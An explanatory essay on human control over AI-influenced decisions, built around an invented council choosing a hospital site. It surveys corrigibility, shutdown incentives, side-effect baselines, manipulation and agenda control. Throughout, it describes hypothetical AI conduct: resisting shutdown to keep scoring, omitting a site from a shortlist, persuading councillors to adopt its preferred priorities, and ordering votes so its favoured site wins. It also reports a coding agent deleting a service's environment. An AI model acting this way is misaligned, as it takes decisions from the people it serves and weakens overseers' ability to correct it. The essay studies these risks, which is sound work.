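# What it means to remain in control when an AI's presence shapes people's choices

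## What does it mean to be in control of a situation?

Being in control of a situation means being able to decide what should happen and make it happen. A sailor whose rudder has snapped can still choose a harbour, but they don't control the voyage because they can't steer the boat there.

Artificial intelligence makes this everyday idea hard to apply. An advanced AI system can obey every instruction it receives and still change what people can do, what they know and sometimes what they want. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, disagree about when the people around such a system remain in control.

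An invented example helps to compare their answers. A town council of three members must choose a site for a hospital. The options are North, River and Hill, and a site needs two votes to win. The council uses an AI system to gather facts about the sites and draft the shortlist. Once the hospital opens, the same system will run the building, including its ventilation and bed allocation. The AI has no vote and does what the council tells it.

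### How an AI shapes a choice without making it

The AI can change the list of options. If it leaves Hill off the shortlist because the road there is steep, a councillor who would have voted for Hill may never think of it. Influencing a decision through the choice or order of the options, without a vote, is called agenda control. The AI can also add options, for example by finding a type of foundation that makes the soft ground at River fit to build on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of a navigation system that detects a closed road and immediately suggests other routes, and counts this as a gain for the driver, who can now change plans in time.

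All three sites may stay on the list even as the AI makes some easier to choose than others. Suppose the AI can prepare the planning documents for North in an afternoon, while those for Hill still take surveyors six months. The council remains free to choose Hill, but it would have to wait months longer for the documents.

Even if every sentence in the AI's summary of River is true, the vote may still depend on whether the summary opens with the flood risk or the bus routes. Some selection is unavoidable, since no summary can include everything.

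Other people may also behave differently because they know the AI is there. Landowners near River, expecting the AI to favour short journeys, could raise their prices before it has written anything. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI might lead to human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether the "mere existence" of a powerful AI system could intimidate or corrupt its creators into using it in ways that harm the public. Their present-day example is social media, where a platform gives its developers a constant incentive to raise engagement, whether or not users benefit. They pose this as a question for research and offer no measurements.

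Dependence builds up more slowly. Critch and Krueger use the word "enfeeblement" for people growing physically or mentally weaker because of help from AI. Chin and colleagues cite some evidence of this from three randomised trials in which people worked on exercises with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fraction problems, these participants solved 57% of the test questions, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Such exercises are very different from hospital planning, but Chin and colleagues also cite a closer case, in which continuous use of AI contributed to a fall in the rate at which endoscopists detected adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous. The effect depends on how people use the tool, though. In a study of management consultants, those who worked through problems with an AI learned new skills, while those who handed over the whole task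 learned none.

The council acquired the AI to influence at least its members' view of the facts, so being in control cannot simply mean being free of the AI's influence.

### Control of an AI and control of a situation

Most writing on "loss of control" is about control of the AI system itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it from the developer's point of view, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes what having control requires, which is that people must be able to direct, oversee, intervene in and override the AI's actions.

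The person or group entitled to instruct, correct or stop an AI is its overseer (some authors say "principal"). In the example this is the council. An AI that lets its overseer do these things, and does not manipulate the overseer, is corrigible. The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who wrote about programmers as the overseers. On their account a corrigible AI meets at least four criteria:

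1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

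These are harder to secure than they look. Suppose an AI maximises a utility function, which is a score it assigns to outcomes. With almost any such function, the AI can expect a higher score if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. If the hospital AI's score is the number of patients it treats, for example, the score stops rising when the council switches it off. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty for deception does not remove the problem, because the AI would still gain from changing what its programmers believe and would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of "deception" does not cover. They would rather build an AI that never has this incentive, but in 2015 they knew of no design that did everything they wanted.

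Corrigibility is attractive because it doesn't require a full account of what people value. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more "universally neutral" target, since the system only has to remain open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes wrong.

But even a perfectly corrigible AI could leave the council unable to switch it off safely. Suppose that two years after the hospital opens, the council wants the AI switched off. The AI complies at once, but by then nobody on the staff knows how to balance the ventilation or assign beds by hand, and there are patients on the wards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. It concludes that control belongs to the whole arrangement of people and technology, and that placing a human in the chain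 of decisions does not establish it.

Critch and Krueger make a similar point using cars and aircraft. If an AI is flying a plane, ceasing to act may be the most dangerous thing it could do. People usually want a shutdown procedure to hand the situation over safely to humans or other AI systems. A handoff needs someone competent to take over, and corrigibility cannot ensure this because it is a property of the AI.

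The reverse can happen too. If the building contractor uses an AI that the council can't inspect or stop, the council may still get the hospital it wanted, on the site it chose, because the contract requires the contractor to deliver it. Chin and colleagues compare this sort of control to that of a shepherd, who can use a dog to move the flock where it should go without directing each sheep.

People can also lose control of a situation more slowly, in a way that studies of misbehaving AI tend to leave out. Uuk and colleagues use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex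 or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues assess the evidence only for the active kind.

Critch and Krueger define control in terms of the situation rather than the machine. They argue that delegating a task to an AI requires people to be able to comprehend the system, instruct it, and control it. Control is the ability to "retain or regain control of a situation involving an AI system", especially when comprehension and instruction by the normal means have failed. Shutting down, repairing, or dismantling the system would count.

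The definition explains control of an AI in terms of control of a situation, which Critch and Krueger do not explain. This does little harm for their purpose, because their subject is human extinction and hardly anyone would dispute that an extinct humanity has lost control. The hospital is a less obvious case. If the council votes for River after reading a shortlist that an AI drafted, nobody could use the 2020 definition to work out whether the council was in control.

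### Setting goals and getting them

To fill this gap, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. For example, many different states of the world would satisfy the goal of "a working hospital at Hill within five years."

The qualifications rule out cases that would otherwise count as control. Nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light, because it is impossible, or of winning a fair lottery, because success would be luck. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so a person who wants it to rise is not in control of the sunrise. Likewise, if the national government had already started building at North and meant to finish, a council vote for North would not show that the council was in control.

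Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to achieve them. The council is an entity, and its system includes its staff, budget, contractors and the AI. The two can overlap, as when councillors carry out their own decisions. An AI with enough autonomy can also count as an entity.

They describe the relation between goals and systems with a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), whose value is "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if it has a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = "yes". The council might therefore be in control of building at North but not at Hill, if no contractor will work on the slope. An entity is in control without qualification if it only ever sets goals and chooses systems for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = "yes".

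Taken alone, that last condition is too easy to meet. A council that had come to want only what the AI makes easy would always meet it. Chin and colleagues add that an entity in control can set its goals freely, which helps, but they do not say how to tell a freely chosen goal from one that the AI has prompted. They also leave the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to be settled case by case. A 95% success rate, for example, might be acceptable for some purposes but disastrous for a ventilator.

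The definition becomes more useful once they break it down into four requirements.

**Setting and resetting goals.** Goals come in levels. Ideals, such as a healthy town, are at the top, followed by strategic goals (a hospital that every resident can reach within half an hour), tactical goals (a site) and operational goals (a soil survey at River next month). If the survey shows that River floods, the council should be able to drop the site and keep the strategic goal. The council could also fail to set a goal, because its three members might each vote for a different one of the three sites. An AI can make goals harder to reset. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an expensive AI system to pursue certain goals, and is later reluctant to change those goals because it would need to replace the system. A building system designed around the River site could similarly make the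 council reluctant to switch sites.

To achieve a goal, a system needs a working control loop. It has to sense what is going on, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again to find out what its intervention did. The deciding step links each thing the system might sense to a response. This is close to what computer scientists call a policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. "If the survey finds a flood risk, recommend Hill; otherwise recommend River" is a small policy. It covers both cases, although only one will arise, so it also specifies what the AI would have done had things gone differently.

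Any part of the loop can fail. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that plans its routes using only data from its timetable app and so undercounts elderly passengers. If the council's AI estimated demand for the hospital from online bookings, it would also undercount elderly people, and the council would choose a site for a population younger than the town's. The hospital would then end up in the wrong place even if the debate and the vote were exemplary.

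In 1956, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of **requisite variety**, under which a system can keep its affairs in order only if it has enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbs them. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter lacks requisite variety in a blizzard. Capacity includes speed, so a council that meets once a month cannot correct an AI that adjusts the wards every minute unless the council has set limits in advance or given someone on the spot the power to step in.

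Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety), and hold that effective variety is what counts. The council has the legal power to reject the AI's shortlist, but if its members would never use that power, whatever the shortlist contained, that power adds nothing to their effective variety.

AI can also make people's surroundings harder to cope with. Courts now face evidence that takes much less effort to fake than to check, and scientific journals have a similar problem with AI-generated papers. A planning office that can read fifty objections to a hospital may be unable to handle five thousand written with AI.

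**Aligned subsystems.** In this framework, two goals are aligned if pursuing one contributes to the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. Suppose the council tells the AI to rank the sites by cost per bed, and the AI correctly puts Hill first. But the council wanted a hospital that people could get to, and used cost per bed because it was easy to state. The AI has followed its instruction, but the council's goal has suffered. Tighter rules only partly solve this, because each rule that keeps the AI in line with the council's wishes also tends to reduce what the AI can do in an emergency. The council therefore has to compromise between alignment and variety.

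Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the four requirements overlap. They discuss the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which can be described as a lack of variety (a rubber seal could not cope with the cold) or as a misalignment between launching on schedule and launching safely. The framework is therefore better suited to finding where control is failing than to measuring it, and it gives no figure for how much control the council has.

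### How people can lose control when no AI gains it

If control is the ability to set and achieve goals, one party can lose it without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI is enough to cause such a loss. Stories about AI takeover usually describe control passing from people to the machine instead. Control does sometimes pass from one party to another, as when a delivery driver steals parcels and the company loses control of them to the driver.

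One of their cases is an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business in December 2025, which lasted more than 13 hours. An AI coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rewritten the environment behind one of the company's services. The outage kept people who relied on the service from doing what they had planned, without making any machine better able to pursue its own plans.

The payments company Klarna offers a slower example. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. Service later got worse, particularly in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Klarna's managers had made every decision themselves, but they had lost some of their capacity to give customers the service they intended. Klarna recovered only because it could still hire.

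The same could happen to the hospital. If the AI fails one night in January and the staff cannot run the building without it, neither the council nor the AI controls the hospital any longer. Many towns could be in this position at once if they bought from the same supplier. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, in late 2025, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces.

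Chin and colleagues accept that this makes loss of control common. It happens whenever someone misses a train or a government loses an election. One could object that it is then too common to worry about, but they reply that one must always ask who has lost control, and at what level. A council that gives up River after a bad survey and builds its hospital at North has lost a tactical goal but kept the strategic one. It would lose the strategic goal if it could not keep the hospital open.

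That reply separates serious losses from trivial ones, but it does not identify which losses the AI caused. The hospital might have closed anyway because of a nursing shortage. To know what the AI changed, we would have to compare the town as it is with the town as it would have been without the AI, and the definition includes no such comparison.

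## Why can control not mean that the AI has no influence?

Control cannot mean that the AI has no influence, because no useful AI could meet that standard, and an AI could come close to meeting it while leaving people with no control. The standard is the simplest way to compare the town with the AI to the town without it. It counts the council as in control if the council makes the same decision in both. Nobody would need to sort good influences from bad ones, because any influence would count as a loss of control.

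### Why an AI cannot avoid influencing people

Chin and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an AI system, which says its outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Useful outputs do this by changing what somebody knows or can do, so an AI with no such influence would be useless. One of their examples is a small manufacturer that can now put animated instructions on its website, which it previously lacked the resources to make.

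Holding back doesn't remove the AI's influence. Suppose the AI has worked out from old rainfall records that the River site floods, and nobody on the council has asked about flooding. The council will probably choose another site if the AI reports the risk and build at River if it doesn't, so the vote depends on the AI either way. Silence also may not leave the council where it would have been without an AI. Without one, the council might have hired a hydrologist, who would have found the problem.

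An AI that did nothing could still affect people who knew about it, like the landowners near River. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that candidates for selection present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them. Their belief that AI particularly values analytical traits is enough to produce this change.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) tried to define an AI that changes the world very little. They suggested sealing it in a box that would keep people from seeing whether it was on, so that its mere existence had no effect, whereas such boxes are usually meant to stop an AI from acting. But once the AI visibly does something, news of it might affect economic policy or the development of AI. The AI must then, they warn, "either do nothing, or have a large impact". Such a box would hardly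 work for the council, which would need to know the AI was there in order to use it.

Armstrong and Levinstein also discuss influence that nobody could foresee. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They think this should count as a low impact, since many minor things could have swung the vote, and they propose counting only effects that could be predicted. Under that rule, the breakfast's effect on the election wouldn't count, but the flood report's effect on the council would, because the AI can predict quite well what the council will do when it learns that River floods.

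Ordering the AI to cancel out its own influence would be worse. The reference page *low impact* imagines an AI that has to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. It might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant, or edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted. Comparing the programmers' behaviour with what it would have been without the AI would then show no difference, even though the programmers had completely lost control.

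So people can be in control while an AI influences them, and they can lose control even if their behaviour doesn't change. A definition of control has to specify which influences take it away.

### Measuring influence against a baseline

One repair is to allow some influence and measure it. This requires a baseline, an imagined situation to compare with the actual one. Most work on baselines comes from research on side effects, which are unwanted changes an AI makes while pursuing its goal, such as breaking a vase that is in its way. These researchers wanted to limit damage, not to define human control, but they also had to work out what an AI had changed. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes, they usually pick a baseline, often one in which the AI takes no action, and penalise departures from it.

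Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the AI's total reward at each step as

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task when the AI takes action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at that moment. The function *d* measures how far apart those two states are, and *β* sets how much the difference matters. They compare three baselines:

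- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the AI began work.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the beginning.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the AI had acted as it did up to now, but skipped its latest step.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this differs slightly from inaction, because an AI that is on but idle can still influence its surroundings by being there. The landowners who raise their prices before the AI has written anything would be an example.

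The choice of baseline can reverse how an act is judged. Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase that will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The AI earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and does so. Whether it should then put the vase back depends on the baseline.

Compared with the starting state, putting it back is a harmful change, since the vase was whole at the start and will now break. Compared with inaction, it is no change at all. The vase would have broken if the AI had never acted, so the unbroken vase is the departure from the baseline, and the AI can end the penalty by letting it break. Compared with stepwise inaction, putting the vase back is harmful again, because skipping that one step would leave the vase safely off the belt. (The vase takes a few steps to break, so this last comparison has to look ahead at what would follow each choice.)

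Krakovna and colleagues tested this case with a simple learning agent in a simulated world. In five of the eight versions of the penalty they tried with the inaction baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They call this offsetting. The agent never did it with the stepwise baseline.

Comparing the world with its starting state works for the vase but fails when other people are also making changes. In another simulation, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the world could never return to its starting state. With two of the three ways of measuring distance from that state, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, although this didn't help it reach its own goal any sooner. An AI that treated the council's opinions this way would have a reason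 to stop councillors from changing their minds, even when they did so after talking to residents.

The stepwise inaction baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any step leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an AI would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues find the same fault wherever a task needs continuous control, as the hospital's ventilation does. They also discuss an AI that opens the front door to go shopping and ought to close it, in case the wind knocks over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the AI receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it. Some offsetting is therefore desirable, and they conclude that no existing baseline allows it while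 preventing undesirable offsetting.

The vase problem also arises with the council. Suppose the AI reports in March that River floods, and the council switches from River to North. In April the AI considers talking the council back round to River. This would count as influence under the stepwise baseline, because the council would otherwise stay with North. But under the inaction baseline it would undo the AI's influence, because the council would have chosen River if the AI had never said anything. "Respect the council's own decision" could therefore mean leaving the council with North or talking it back round to River.

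Even with the right baseline, the measurement would show only how much the AI had changed the outcome. If a true report that River floods and a false one both move the vote from River to North, they move it equally far from the baseline, but only the false report deprives the council of control. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen.

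*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, argues that a meaningful measure of an AI's influence has to reflect which changes people care about. Otherwise, killing every human would count as trivial compared with a tiny shift in the Earth's motion that displaced the planets over a billion years. This is a problem for the whole approach because its attraction, as *low impact* explains, was that one could measure the size of an AI's influence without first separating acceptable changes from bad ones.

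Nobody can say what the AI changed without a baseline, though a baseline alone is not enough to define control. Some definitions of control compare what people can achieve when the AI is switched on with what they can achieve when it is switched off.

### Armstrong's valet

Perhaps the kind of influence matters more than the amount. Corrigibility rules out manipulation, so a corrigible AI might seem to leave people in control by definition. In *The limits of corrigibility*, a LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong (2018) takes corrigibility to mean roughly being helpful to the user and "keeping the user in control", and asks what an AI would have to know to do this.

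He imagines a valet to an ageing billionaire who is writing his will. The billionaire wants to look through the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see every photo, so the valet could manipulate the decision by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. The valet should instead bring a representative selection or, better still, ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and choose photos relevant to them.

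The advice is harder to follow when the criteria are unreliable. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? What if only manipulation would get him to admit it? Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. The valet could try to keep the present man in control, or the past man, or the past man as the present one remembers him.

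In Armstrong's last version, the billionaire gives his money to charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress administrative costs, animal welfare or the needs of people close to home. Any of these would fit what the billionaire already believes, and each would leave him with different values.

A list of forbidden methods, such as lies and threats, would not settle these cases. Armstrong argues that no such list would be complete if an AI could talk anyone into anything during a pleasant hour's conversation. We would have to judge the AI by the result, comparing what the person now does, believes and values with some idealised version of what they should. This is another baseline, and a very demanding one, because the AI would have to work out most of what the person truly values, or at least a range of acceptable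 answers. Armstrong asks why an AI that knew this should not pursue those values directly. He concludes that strong corrigibility requires solving the problem of human values, and adds little once someone has solved it. Weaker forms could still serve as "training wheels" while people build safer systems.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose use of corrigibility Armstrong was discussing, replied in the comments that one could look instead at what the AI is trying to do. He would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it answered that it wanted to change his beliefs in a way he didn't endorse, he would tell it to stop, and it would. If it gave a misleading answer, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency, unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. Christiano thinks the difference between an AI that corrects itself and one that keeps up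 such lies is clear enough to base a definition on. He calls corrigibility a "basin of attraction", meaning that a nearly corrigible AI will help its user remove the remaining faults.

Armstrong thought this was the best version of corrigibility he had seen, but doubted it would help with the charities. He also pointed out that true answers can mislead. For example, the valet could truthfully say that he was trying to help the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

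Wei Dai raised a problem that could arise even with a completely honest AI. In Dai's example, the AI gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. It openly offers to discuss whether its user should change a particular value, and presents the arguments as clearly as it can, which also makes them very persuasive. The user could ask any number of questions, get an honest answer to each and still end up with the wrong view. Dai then asked whether the AI should be corrigible to the user as they were before the conversation or as they are after it. If it is corrigible to the earlier user, nothing pulls it back to that user's beliefs once it has changed them, but if it is corrigible to the later user, it can change the views it is supposed to follow.

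Christiano chose the current user. He accepted that the AI could change that user's values, as many other things do. He wanted it to change them in the way the user wants, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected without it. Dai answered that people often have little idea how they want their values to change, which leaves the AI to decide, and that small mistakes could grow into large ones. Christiano agreed that these were open problems that corrigibility does not solve, but thought them less urgent. He suggested that AI may cause less unendorsed change in people's values than compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties have caused over the last few centuries.

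Armstrong's argument is most convincing when the person's values are unformed, as when the billionaire chooses a charity. The AI needs much less knowledge when the goal is already fairly clear. It can see that a forged flood report would interfere with building a working hospital without knowing what the council should ultimately value. But some of the council's choices will be more like the billionaire's.

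### Four test cases

Four versions of the hospital story separate these difficulties. A good definition of control should either match the ordinary judgment about each version or give a reason to revise that judgment. In these versions, the AI "favours" a site if the AI's own scoring ranks it highest, whatever the council wants.

The council is leaning towards the River site. The AI correctly reports that the site floods, along with everything else of similar importance it has found about all three sites. The council checks the report and votes for North.

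Most people would say that the council is in control, even though the AI's report decided the vote. The council wanted a hospital that works, and it now knows more about how to get one. It would have been worse off if its vote had stayed the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI systems often give answers that match a user's stated preferences instead of the facts, and that this can impair people's ability to make informed decisions. An AI that kept quiet about the floods because the council liked River would be doing something similar.

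**Loaded shortlist.** The AI disfavours Hill and leaves it off the shortlist. Everything the AI writes about North and River is true. The council would have chosen Hill, but doesn't notice that it is missing and votes for North.

Here most people would say that the council has lost at least some control over the choice of site. The three members voted freely, but they didn't know that the AI had removed the option they wanted. But if the council had told the AI to exclude steep sites, the AI would have been carrying out the council's own decision when it left out Hill. The loss is easy to reverse, since a single resident who asks about Hill could get the council to consider it again.

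In the **indispensable manager** case, the hospital has been open for two years. The AI would stop at once if told to, but patients would die before the staff relearned how to run the building by hand. The AI has never deceived anyone or encouraged the staff to forget how.

Most people would say that the council no longer controls whether the AI keeps running, because it cannot stop the AI without causing more harm than it could accept. They might hesitate to say that the town has lost control to the AI. The hospital would also lose patients if its surgeons walked out or its electricity failed, and few people would say that the town has lost control to its surgeons. The council can still set the hospital's goals and see them carried out. It has lost the ability to change its mind about the AI, but it could recover that ability by training staff before ordering the AI to stop.

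At first the council wants a hospital close to where most residents live, so it prefers River. The AI favours North, where running costs are lowest. Over several months of briefings, it persuades the councillors to care more about running costs than distance, without lying or hiding any options. They vote unanimously for North and are pleased with the result.

People would probably disagree most about this case. Many would say the council has lost control, especially if the AI set out to change the members' minds without their realising. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that seem human to their users, describes how framing, sequence and gentle repetition can make a course of action feel like the user's own. It argues that surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy. But the councillors might also have changed their priorities after months of talking to the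 town's treasurer, and most people would call that persuasion. People also dispute whether any principled line separates such advice from manipulation. Asking the councillors won't settle the matter, because they will say they got the hospital they wanted.

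## Can the AI be in control when people make every decision?

An AI can be in control of a decision that people make. It may control their options, or be ready to overturn any choice it opposes. In the hospital story, the council casts every vote, but its votes have little effect if the AI can get whichever site it favours by rearranging the ballot. The harder cases are an AI that only knows how the council will vote, and one that could overrule the council but never does.

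### Agenda control

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) at the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to describe how people could lose their say. The model is about decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. On the council, any two of the three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three, all made up of people.

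Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce people's collective power to decide:

- Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people hold decision-making roles. Suppose a councillor retires, nobody fills the seat, and a site still needs two votes. The remaining members now have to agree, and they form the only minimal coalition.
- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. If the AI takes the empty seat, there are three minimal coalitions again, but two of them include the AI.
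- AI agenda control means that the AI shapes which options reach the people who decide, as in the loaded shortlist.

They propose tracking the change by measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That alone does not show that an AI has taken over, because the council with an empty seat, whose two members are both human, would also be in this state if every decision needed two votes.

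Agenda control is harder to detect by counting members. In an interview about the work, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the subtlest of the mechanisms, because people do not know about the options the AI has excluded. He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate would reveal little about the loaded shortlist, since the council cannot override an omission it hasn't noticed. The rate would also be low if the AI's advice were good. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters, but the council would meet that minimum even with Hill missing from the list, because all its members are human.

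Boudreaux says that humans would no longer be in charge once AI has shaped all the options they see. This seems too strict. If the AI lists every site that meets the council's own criteria, it has shaped the options, but the council still chooses among all the sites it would have wanted to consider. But an AI can sometimes determine the result without hiding anything.

### How the order of votes can pick the winner

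Suppose all three sites are on the list, and the councillors rank them as follows:

- The first councillor prefers North to River, and River to Hill.
- The second prefers River to Hill, and Hill to North.
- The third prefers Hill to North, and North to River.

They vote on two sites at a time. The loser drops out, and the winner faces the remaining site. Everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer.

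North beats River by two votes to one, since the first and third councillors prefer it. River beats Hill and Hill beats North by the same margin. Each site loses to another, so the result depends on which two the councillors vote on first.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Site chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| River against Hill | River | River against North | North |
| Hill against North | Hill | Hill against River | River |
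| North against River | North | North against Hill | Hill |

The site that enters last wins every time. An AI that schedules the votes can therefore get the site it favours by entering it last. It does not need to know the councillors' rankings, because entering last never hurts a site's chances when people vote sincerely.

A cycle like this is known as the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a more general result about options that differ along two or more dimensions, such as a hospital's cost and its distance from the town centre. He assumed that each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal. If every option loses a majority vote to some other option, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore lead people who always vote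 for the option they prefer to any outcome, including one that all of them like less than the one they started with.

The councillors could try to defend themselves by voting strategically. Suppose the AI holds North back for the second vote, and they foresee that North would beat River but lose to Hill. The first vote is then effectively a choice between North and Hill. The second councillor, who likes North least, votes for Hill instead of River, and Hill wins. But the order still determines the result. With strategic voters, holding River back produces North, and holding Hill back produces River. An AI that predicted the councillors would vote this way could choose a different order.

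Power over the order has limits, because a site that two councillors rank first wins in any order. Each councillor can rank three sites in six ways, which makes 216 combinations for the council, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. Real preferences aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so this doesn't estimate how often cycles occur, but it does show that the example is a special case. Leaving a site off the list is far more powerful, because it can defeat even a unanimous favourite.

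The council could also discover a bad voting order more easily than a missing site. If it voted on all three pairs, it would see the cycle and could decide openly how to break it, perhaps by drawing lots.

An AI can determine a result without controlling it. If the AI had scheduled the votes alphabetically, without favouring any site, the order would still have determined which site won, much as a coin toss might. Chin and colleagues define control as involving setting a goal as well as achieving it, so the AI controls the choice of site only if it arranges the votes to get the site it favours.

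### Does knowing what people will choose take away their choice?

An AI that knows the councillors' rankings could get the site it prefers in a single vote by choosing which two sites to put on the shortlist. The council will choose North over River, River over Hill, and Hill over North.

The same reasoning applies to any menu, meaning any set of options that someone offers other people. Let *c*(*m*) be what they will choose from menu *m*. An AI that knows *c*(*m*) for every menu it is allowed to offer can bring about any of those choices.

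How much power this gives the AI depends on the people and on the rules. Suppose a mayor decides alone and ranks Hill first, North second and River last. She will choose Hill whenever it is on the menu, and North if the menu contains only North and River. The AI could get River only by offering it alone or only with worse options, such as a disused quarry. If the rules require the AI to list all three sites, it has only one menu to offer, so the mayor will choose Hill and the AI can't use its foresight to change that.

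Prediction alone therefore leaves people in control. If an AI wrote "Hill" on a piece of paper and sealed it in an envelope before the mayor decided, she would still have exactly the same choice. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion, but a perfectly predicted choice is not excluded, because the hospital's location, unlike the sunrise, still depends on the mayor's decision.

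The online discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* shows how easily people confuse the two ideas. The opening post imagines an AI that understands people better than they understand themselves and can achieve any of its goals. The post argues that people's choices would then be predetermined and only the experience of choosing would remain. One reply points out that if the universe is deterministic, choices are already predetermined without any AI.

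Another reply describes an extreme case in which an AI calculates that someone would be a tiny fraction of a percent better off drinking water at 10:04:22 than three seconds later, and arranges their surroundings so that they drink at the earlier time. If the AI did this with everything, the commenter thinks, people would lose control completely. But an AI could predict a choice just as well without acting to bring about the result it preferred.

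People might not notice which kind of AI they were living with. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that repeated interactions with a very capable AI could reduce people's ability to affect the world without reducing their sense of agency. The mayor would feel as free choosing North from a list designed to produce that choice as she would choosing it from a full list.

A difficulty remains when an AI can predict what people will choose from any set of options. If the council asks it for a shortlist of two, it must offer some pair, and it cannot avoid knowing what the council would choose from each possible pair. A commenter in the online discussion suggests that an AI might deliberately limit its ability to predict people. But then it could not foresee that councillors would misread its report.

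A better remedy is to set a rule for building the menu before the AI knows the result. For example, the council could ask for the two sites with the shortest average journey. The AI would still know which site would win, but it would have offered the same pair if it had expected the other one to win. Somebody other than the AI has to choose the rule, because an AI that can foresee the effect of each menu could also pick a rule that leads to the result it wants.

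### An intervener who never needs to intervene

An AI might also leave the menu of options alone but block any choice it disfavoured. If people chose what it favoured, it would never have to act. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

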